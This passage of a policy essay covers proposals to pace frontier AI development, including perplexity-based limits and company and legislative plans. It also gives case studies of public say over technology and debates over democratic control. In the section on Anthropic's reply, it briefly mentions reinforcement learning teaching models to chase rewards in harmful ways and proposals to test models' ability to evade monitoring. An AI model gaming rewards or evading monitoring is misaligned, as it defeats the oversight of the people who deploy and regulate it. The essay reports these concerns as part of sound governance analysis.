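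Checking would be hard in either case. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions, as the same column points out. Inspectors inside the company can see more. In November, after Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine its internal data, METR found that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei had called for the slowdown while METR was still examining the data. His call may well have been sincere, but a rival who relied on it alone would have misjudged how fast Anthropic was moving.

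### What the developers proposed

An agreement to slow down also needs a way to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on November 22, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.70 but can't predict what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring their models.

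Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and raising the limits as safeguards improve. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training for 11 days in September and said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Common limits would spare cautious companies that disadvantage. But Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that the proposal sets no figure or deadline and names nobody to judge whether a company has met the conditions.

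Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. It describes a model after its first stage of training, and a later stage, reinforcement learning, can make the model far more capable without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and its o3 model scored 0.902, yet o3 was clearly more capable on a broad index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A rule stopping models that scored below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.

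Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways. He would add tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside each company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, so the two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to set limits.

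They differ more on who should enforce the limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which appeared a few hours before OpenAI's proposal, outlined a federal law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. As in his June essay, Amodei wanted a regulator to be able to block dangerous releases, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law would bind companies that don't want to slow down. It would also reduce the need for trust, because a large enough penalty would deter a developer from racing even if it expected its rivals to race.

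### Who is absent when developers agree

Infobae reports that four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company six days after Amodei's September essay, arguing that an agreed slowdown would restrict improvements to products they paid for. Competition law normally protects customers from such agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from that law a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was leading when Amodei asked for a slowdown.

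Smaller developers have a different complaint, the cost of evaluation. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepted evaluators voluntarily and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, which would raise their costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A start-up could not afford that, though a law could exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

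The plan could be a cartel without being harmful. Cartels usually hurt buyers by limiting what they can buy, but when a product endangers other people, those people may want less of it sold. However, the companies would choose how much less, and they share an interest in releasing models. A vote among them would therefore resemble the panel of five biased developers, which approved a harmful release half the time. They would also need a voting rule. If changing the limit required every company to agree, the one most eager to race could block a stricter limit, and a company that was behind could hold back the leader by blocking a higher one.

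In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* held that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 gives governments no role, Infobae notes. Amodei's law would at least involve elected legislators and a regulator. A translator takes no part in the companies' talks, and a limit based on perplexity would not protect her income, because a model can take over her work long before it reaches a score that concerns OpenAI.

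## What happened when people were given a say over a technology?

Ordinary people have had much more influence over some other technologies than over frontier AI. In the 1970s a panel of residents shaped the rules for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Austrian voters kept a finished nuclear plant from opening. AI companies have consulted the public too, but on narrower questions and without promising to follow the answers.

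### Residents judge genetic research in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, usually inside bacteria. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that needed the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) recounts that some Harvard biologists thought this unsafe, and that the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue. In July the city council voted 5–4 to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the suspension, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The universities couldn't ignore the council, because Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers over public health.

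The council also asked for a review board. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter how he had chosen its members (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). He approached residents himself, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a businessman who had once been mayor and a nun from a local hospital. One was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Sullivan had decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also decided against a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and some of them had an interest in the research.

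The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. Scheffler writes that researchers had to prove the work safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the experiments under federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Researchers would have to use a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, and the city would forbid experiments that needed the highest level of containment. Cambridge also made the universities include representatives of laboratory technicians on their safety committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

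Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, both praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the rule about bacteria seemed strict enough for more dangerous experiments, and he thought no other federally funded site followed it. The chairman answered that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board had taken the rule from a study at the University of Michigan. Its members could recognise a sensible precaution that experts had already worked out, and judge whether it was worth the trouble, without being biologists.

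The board could only advise. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that in February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. Even Vellucci voted for them, though he filed a statement recording his opposition. The council had split 5–4 over a three-month suspension seven months before it agreed on these lasting rules.

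The rules had drawbacks. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that they forbade work that federal guidelines allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays, did important gene-cloning experiments at a British military research centre. One councillor, Barbara Ackermann, had argued that the city couldn't stop the research, because scientists shut out of their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

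When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Its managers also noted that Cambridge had already debated safety, while nearby towns might still impose unpredictable rules. Another young company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on neighbouring Somerville after about 200 residents came to discuss its plans and the city seemed ready to consider a ban. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and some 90 of its communities have rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that such rules helped by giving investors stability. The universities probably mattered more, but the rules clearly didn't drive the industry away.

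The city was careless about enforcing the rules. By 1979 the committee that oversaw the research had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. No one noticed the mistake until Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

### A finished power plant that never opened

Austria's first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf near Vienna, was complete and had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum on it. The strongest argument for opening the plant was that the country couldn't waste the money already spent on it, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE.

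Voters rejected the plant on November 5, with 50.47 per cent against it on a turnout of 64 per cent, the House of Austrian History reports. The margin was about 30,000 votes. Within six weeks, parliament passed a law banning the generation of electricity from nuclear fission. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls the vote the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

The vote was partly about Kreisky. He had hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost, and members of the main opposition party then worked especially hard against the plant. The margin was so small that people who only wanted him gone could have decided the outcome. A referendum on a frontier model might also become partly a vote on a president or a famous chief executive if voters linked the model to that person.

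Kreisky at first accepted the result, but he and the next government explored ways to start the plant anyway. Its owners did not agree to wind up the company until March 1985. By then the plant had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), including maintenance and closure. The voters' decision stood, but holding the vote before construction would have saved most of the money.

### Facebook's three elections

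In 2009 Facebook invited its users to vote on new terms of service. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. Facebook held two more such votes in 2012.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 200 million | More than 900 million | More than 1 billion |
| Votes cast | More than 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
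| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| What voters preferred | New rules (about 75%) | Old rules (87%) | Old rules (88%) |
| What Facebook adopted | New rules | New rules | New rules |

Turnout in Facebook's first governance vote was 0.32 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It was below 0.1 per cent in the other two. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook accepted the first result although it wasn't binding. Facebook then overrode the majority in the June 2012 vote. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* records the size of that majority. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) explains that the December changes included abolishing the votes. Users had voted by more than seven to one to keep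 them.

Facebook followed its published rule each time, but the rule made every user who didn't vote count in the company's favour. In December 2012, even 250 million votes against the company would have failed unless another 50 million people had also voted. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that after the first vote, in 2009, the company's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said it would lower the threshold. The threshold was still 30 per cent at the December 2012 vote. Researchers quoted in the same article called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism without giving users control.

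In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) responded on the company's behalf that it had made a real effort to get users to vote, through emails and their news feeds. He also said that users' written comments had led to changes in the proposals. Commenting may therefore have achieved more than voting.

The low turnout doesn't show that users were happy to let Facebook decide, because in 2009 they had to compare two sets of lengthy legal documents, and a single vote had almost no chance of mattering. Austrians, by contrast, had a plain question and a national campaign. Facebook could instead have picked 1,000 users at random and paid them to study the documents. If all 1,000 had taken part, their answers would usually have come within about three percentage points of what all users would have said after the same study.

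### Data centres on the ballot

Companies need data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run frontier models. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The measures that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have supported data centres. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

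Many of the new limits are fairly narrow. The most common type applies only to data centres above a certain power demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Perry, Ohio, voters only required developers seeking certain tax breaks to give the village financial guarantees. Grove City, also in Ohio, will hold a public vote on each very large project. Other places went much further. Monterey Park, California, had already banned data centres in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

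Whoever writes the question for a vote decides whether people can choose a moderate option. Kristin Wade helped gather signatures for a vote next January on whether to ban data centres throughout Coweta County, Georgia. She told CBS News that she would rather not have an outright ban and mainly wants data centres kept to industrial land, but she supports the measure anyway (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, 2026). Unlike the Cambridge board, which could write its own compromise, she can vote only for or against the ban.

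The places that voted were not typical, since many of the measures came from residents who already opposed a project. But in an August survey by Heatmap, 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Winning a vote has not always been enough to stop a project. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters approved a 25-megawatt limit while the developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there. Nine days later Prologis sued the city, arguing that the limit can't apply to a project the city had approved and on which the company had spent more than $42 million (Giella, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, 2026). Construction has continued, according to WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026).

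Trenton says it will defend the limit, but the residents who proposed it have asked to join the case because they don't believe the city, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). City officials had tried to keep the measure off the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered them to hold the vote.

Residents of Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, won new zoning rules that they hoped would stop an Amazon data centre, but at the next meeting the township's trustees declined to pass the one-year pause that residents wanted. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) reports that Amazon has said it will use an appeal to continue building. The industry hopes to persuade other towns to remove their bans, its trade association told WVXU (*Ohio's midterm elections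 pushed back on data centers*, 2026).

Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and farmland, and much of data centres' work is unrelated to AI, so none of this amounts to a vote on frontier AI. If one town refuses a data centre, the company can build it in another and train the same model there. But enough refusals could slow AI by making computing power scarcer. Companies had delayed or cancelled more than 145 projects nationwide by early August, according to S&P Global figures in HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

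### Asking the public how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic normally trains its models on principles it writes itself, in a document it calls a constitution, but it also trained a model on the public's version. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that model gave less biased answers in some areas than the one trained on the company's own principles.

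Some of the public's principles were too vague to be much use. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, quotes "AI should be more convenient" as an example. It blames the organisers for not telling participants enough about the task or how language models work. The Cambridge board, by comparison, spent four months learning about its subject. The experiment also changed little about how Anthropic works. A small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

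OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 in May 2023, and nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reported that one winning team found participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. People also trusted a process more when it combined AI with other steps, such as editing by experts or a final vote. OpenAI said it was designing a way to use public input in training its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

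A later project had a clearer effect. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes where they didn't.

OpenAI describes follow-up work with the same test questions in which participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much they cared about each criterion for a good answer. A high rating for one criterion didn't limit their ratings for others, so the scale, unlike quadratic voting, gave people no reason not to exaggerate. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw them, so one person's good idea could not change anyone else's mind.

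Meta came closer to real deliberation. In 2022, it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024, Meta held two Community Forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered questions such as how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. Rose, who worked at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the programme has grown into an effort by several companies. Landemore admires the forums but names no Meta product that changed because of them.

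The largest exercise was also the least like a decision. Over one week in 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. With so many answers, chance hardly affects the totals, but everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude, which would exclude, for example, a translator who had lost her customers to AI and refused to use it.

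### Did consultation move any power?

The Odyssean Institute complains that OpenAI's grant programme was purely advisory and unconnected to the company's release decisions. It compares the programme to "market research masquerading as a public good". Its article also quotes Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks more public participation is the wrong remedy and would rather make government agencies more democratic. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials still make the important decisions in private.

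Rose concedes that companies could easily keep the early experiments separate from their main decisions. He thinks they now have more reason to listen, because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk. He proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to apply them. OpenAI can also cite the changes to its Model Spec, and it describes such consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI.

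Rose's argument is convincing when listening improves the product, as with a less biased model, which benefits both Anthropic and its customers. It is much less convincing when the public wants something expensive, such as a six-month delay. Facebook's users got their way only when they agreed with the company. None of the AI consultations let participants decide whether to release a model, so a company could follow all the advice it received and still make that decision alone.

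The Cambridge board was also only advisory, but it advised an elected council that could regulate Harvard. If Harvard had chosen the members, set the question and decided which recommendations to adopt, the same eight or nine people might have written the same report with far less effect. An AI company that wanted its consultations to have more influence could let an outside body choose the questions. It could also promise in advance to follow the answers, or at least to publish its reasons for rejecting them.

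### What the polls of 2026 can tell

Polls reach people who would never join a panel or vote on Facebook's terms. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports an October poll in Ohio in which 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

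These answers are hard to turn into a policy. More people supported a pause than regulation, even though a pause is more drastic. One reason may be that the pause included data centres, so it could attract people who only wanted to stop one being built near their homes. The polls also don't show how long a delay people would accept, or what they would give up for it. In an election-day poll reported by HeadTopics, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the subject came last among the five issues in the survey.

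People may also change their minds when they study a question. The Cambridge board began by demanding proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt and ended by allowing most of the research. On a similar panel about AI, some members who want a pause might drop the idea after hearing from patients waiting for new drugs, and some who oppose a pause might support it after seeing the results of safety tests.

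The polls are still good evidence that the public wants more caution than it is getting. Question wording can easily shift a result by several points, but it is unlikely to explain all of an 86 per cent majority.

### From one city to the whole world

Cambridge and Austria could enforce their decisions because the laboratory and the power plant stood on their land. Cambridge could stop its own offices from using an AI model, but not a company in San Francisco from releasing one. A national government has far more control, though a developer might move abroad, as Gilbert did with his experiments. Moving would be harder for a frontier developer than for a chemist, because frontier developers need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity.

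Timing also matters. Austria voted after it had built the plant, and Trenton voted after Prologis had started work. In both places people could argue that stopping would waste money already spent, and Prologis claims a legal right to finish. A developer that had spent billions on training would probably make the same argument if the public objected just before release. The public would be in a stronger position if the rules were set before training began.

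Cambridge also kept the task manageable by having its board set rules for a whole class of experiments and leaving committees to apply them. The process took seven months from the first suspension to the new law. That would be far too slow for judging every new model separately, but it is reasonable for setting rules that last several years. One successful panel is weak evidence, though, and people may remember Cambridge partly because it went well. Sullivan also chose the members himself, and another city manager might have chosen worse.

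Of the votes described here, only Facebook's were open to people all over the world, and they had by far the lowest turnout. Random selection could avoid that problem, and Meta's forums suggest that people in dozens of countries can discuss a difficult question online. Landemore favors eventually holding a global citizens' assembly on AI. But the Cambridge board's advice became law because a city council adopted it, and no elected body could make an assembly's advice law for the whole world.

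## Do people already have an equal say through elected government?

Cambridge's voters had elected the council that adopted the board's advice. Many people think that elections like this already give citizens all the equality they can reasonably demand. Their argument runs:

1. People who live under common rules should have an equal say in them.
2. In a democracy, citizens elect the lawmakers with equal votes.
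3. Lawmakers can regulate AI releases as strictly as they like, or leave the decision to developers.
4. So developers have only the power that the voters' representatives allow them, and they owe nobody a further vote.

The argument starts from the same idea as Christiano's case for an equal say over common rules. Supporters of wider participation tend to overlook a point in its favor, which is that another vote can make people's say less equal. If Congress allowed a certain kind of model and a panel of ChatGPT users then blocked one, those users would have influenced the decision twice and everyone else only once.

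### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people more directly in decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He has five objections:

1. Direct participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer any demand for legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing structures of governance.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
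4. It is morally short-sighted, and so creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For an AI regulator, that might mean publishing its rules, hearing objections to them and answering to elected legislators.

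The objection about legitimation is strongest for ordinary products, because a developer that offers a chatbot coerces hardly anyone. It is weaker for a model that exposes outsiders to serious danger. But a regulator could authorise that risk without a public vote, so Himmelreich could accept that the objection is weaker there and keep his conclusion.

The time required shows why he worries about resources. If each of the roughly 260 million American adults spent an hour studying a single release, together they would spend as much time as 1.6 million people working full-time for a month. People with two jobs or small children would find that hour hardest to spare, so people with free time would gain influence. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same worry and favors indirect democratic oversight, though it adds that AI might make it easier for people to deliberate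 and contest decisions. A panel of 1,000 people working 40 hours each would need only 40,000 hours, and a government could pay them. The objection therefore rules out asking everyone about every release, but a government could still ask a paid panel about the general rules.

### Mosques, chatbots and majorities

The writer Andy Masley worries more about what a majority might do with its power. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he contrasts two kinds of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of their government without forcing one way of life on each other. A homogenizing democracy tries to discover the values of a good majority and makes everyone live by them.

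Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If the residents vote on everything anyone builds there, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. He also asks whether a product should be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest are indifferent. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and Masley thinks it would be wrong for everyone else to vote to ban them.

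He does not extend this protection to technology that spreads powerful weapons or concentrates wealth and power in the labs. In his view, voters may demand limits on such technology, just as they may decide whether their neighbours can own nuclear weapons. By his argument, then, they may not restrict a chatbot merely because they dislike it, but they may restrict a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. Someone has to decide which of these a new model resembles, and elected lawmakers, with courts to protect minorities, seem better placed to do so than the company selling it.

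Masley also warns that people who want chatbots to reflect the public's values might not like the result. He writes that a model that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution and much more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI.

The same difficulty can arise with participants. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalled an ethics board that Google had set up with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. Campaigners objected to past remarks about gay and transgender people by one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Several members left, and the board, which had taken two years to prepare, collapsed within a week. A panel that represented the whole American public would include many people with views like hers.

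### Which replies succeed?

Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is among the main defenders of public control. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight sceptical arguments. Zimmermann and her colleagues call them traps because each seems plausible at first but turns out to be a misconception. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early and for the wrong reasons. Even if all eight arguments fail, that would not show that anyone is entitled to vote on a release.

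In *How to really democratize AI*, which she wrote alone, Zimmermann answers the complaint that democracies decide badly. She admits that they can be slow, that misinformation can mislead voters and that polarised societies may ignore experts, but she thinks control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse. This is a good reply to someone who would leave releases to the companies. It does not answer Himmelreich, who wants better public agencies, not more power for corporate boards. The worry about majorities also remains, since a majority can overlook a minority no matter whose power it has replaced.

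Zimmermann's argument is stronger against the claim that further participation is redundant. She writes that technology companies like to call themselves "aligned with democratic values" merely because they operate in a democracy. Existing institutions make further participation redundant only if they already do what it would do. A capable regulator that can refuse a release comes close to meeting that condition, but the United States has no such regulator.

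Other people say that public control is impossible because a few firms already dominate AI and hardly anyone understands it. Zimmermann replies that this belief can be self-fulfilling because it keeps the public passive. She wants journalists and activists to expose deals between governments and AI companies before officials sign them. In Germany, for example, several states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData, that hide its origin.

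Himmelreich's last objection, that participation is the wrong response to injustice, is partly right, because a vote would not give a translator her income back. Zimmermann's 2026 book, *Democratizing AI*, combines participation with regulation, stronger unions for tech workers and investment in publicly owned open-source AI. But those unions would not represent the translator. She would need a law that shared some of AI's gains with people like her, and an elected legislature is the body that could pass one.

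### What OpenAI asked Congress to do

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its own plan for such a legislature. The plan says that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules for AI. It centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, and would divide power as follows.

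| | Role under OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|
| Congress | Sets the requirements, funds CAISI and overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |
| CAISI | Evaluates the most capable models before public release and recommends safeguards, but cannot approve or block a release |
| Developers | Decide whether to release, and publish the findings and their response |
| Outside auditors | Check each large developer's compliance once a year |
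| States | Keep control of other matters, such as youth protection and electricity |
| Developers' employees | Can report severe risks with protection from retaliation |
| Users, other workers and the public | Can read what developers publish |

CAISI would also have a deadline. If it did not finish an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year and developers submitted 15 models, five could be released before anyone in government had finished testing them.

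The blueprint would still improve on the voluntary framework, because developers of the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation and tell the public what CAISI found. If Congress passed it, elected representatives would have openly chosen to let developers make the final decision on releases. That choice would be democratic, whether or not it was wise. Anthropic's competing proposal, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, could have the same democratic authority.

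Khan (2026) examines the blueprint line by line in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Her main worry is that Congress could override state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as losing control of a model. In the meantime, California would have lost a law that already works, with nothing to replace it. Khan also points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

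A developer would write its own safety framework and decide what to remove from its public reports as a trade secret. The yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the removals were justified. Khan suggests giving a regulator the full reports in confidence. She also says that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than the private assessors OpenAI wants to certify.

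Khan notes that the blueprint defines safety to cover only catastrophic dangers, leaving out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She thinks this choice is defensible but also convenient for companies that build frontier models. Under this definition, even a complete and well-funded CAISI would never consider the translator's livelihood.

Khan accepts that a company may propose a law, but argues that lawmakers need enough expertise to develop their own policies. She says that merely ratifying what a developer had written would not meet the spirit of a democratic process.

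### Rules that Congress never passed

While Congress considered such plans, the executive branch made its own arrangements under Executive Order 14409. These have some democratic authority because voters elected the president and an earlier Congress passed the statute that authorizes the export controls.

But voters can control officials only if they know what the officials decided, can tell who is responsible, and can reward or punish them for it. Voters can't read the framework because it hasn't been published, and they can't easily tell whom to blame for a delayed model because there are conflicting accounts of who decides. Since the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, voters who dislike his AI policy can punish only his party.

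A statute would usually bring more safeguards. When an American agency makes binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving this process out, and the same criticism applies more strongly to rules that only a small circle has seen. Publishing the rules and inviting comments would require no extra vote and would make the executive more democratic in the way Himmelreich recommends, so his case against participation does not justify a secret framework.

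Speed is the best excuse for acting without Congress. An administration that learns of a dangerous model in June can't wait until the next year for a law. That urgency could justify a temporary order, but not keeping the framework secret for months after officials had finished it.

### Money and votes in the 2026 elections

The argument from elected government also assumes that equal votes give people roughly equal influence over lawmakers, but the AI industry has spent heavily to influence lawmakers. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A million people would each have to give more than $100 to match that sum. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates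 who favour stronger safeguards. Both sums were early commitments, not totals for the whole campaign.

Masley, who is generally friendly to AI, writes that some local political fights have become proxy battles between OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding on both sides is better than funding on one, because voters hear more than one view. But both views came from people with a stake in the industry, and translators had no group of comparable size to argue for them.

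*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes much further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to control AI companies. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that American voters "were powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage. The paper's claim seems too strong, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with one order, and voters in dozens of places limited data centres despite the industry's objections. The order shows that a government can overpower an AI company, though not that it will when voters want it to.

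On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, since more than half said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote. But the poll doesn't show what those voters wanted done. Someone who wanted both stricter AI rules and lower taxes had only one vote to express both wishes.

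The new majority may still be unable to pass a strict law if Trump vetoes it. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's veto is also democratic, since voters elected him. But if the two sides can't agree, developers will keep deciding whether to deploy frontier AI, even if most voters and most legislators would prefer a regulator.

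The Senate does not give people equal votes either. Each state elects two senators, so a resident of Wyoming has more than 60 times the representation of a resident of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The election has nevertheless changed what Congress is discussing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would override stricter ones too. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original bill with her, has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety, and an association of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their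 own jurisdictions.

For Americans, then, elections are only a partial answer. Citizens can gain control over releases by voting, and in November they used their votes to replace many of their lawmakers. As of December, lawmakers had not made rules for releases, so it would be premature to say that the public has consented to the developers' power. A statute would remedy this, and it would do more for political equality than giving users seats on OpenAI's board.

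### People who cannot vote in America

Most of the people whom American models affect would have no say in even an excellent American law. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Consider a translator in Brazil who works for publishers in New York. Brazil's congress, which she helps elect, could restrict AI translation at home, but it could not stop her customers from replacing her with a model. Lawmakers in Washington have much more power over that, but she cannot vote for them.

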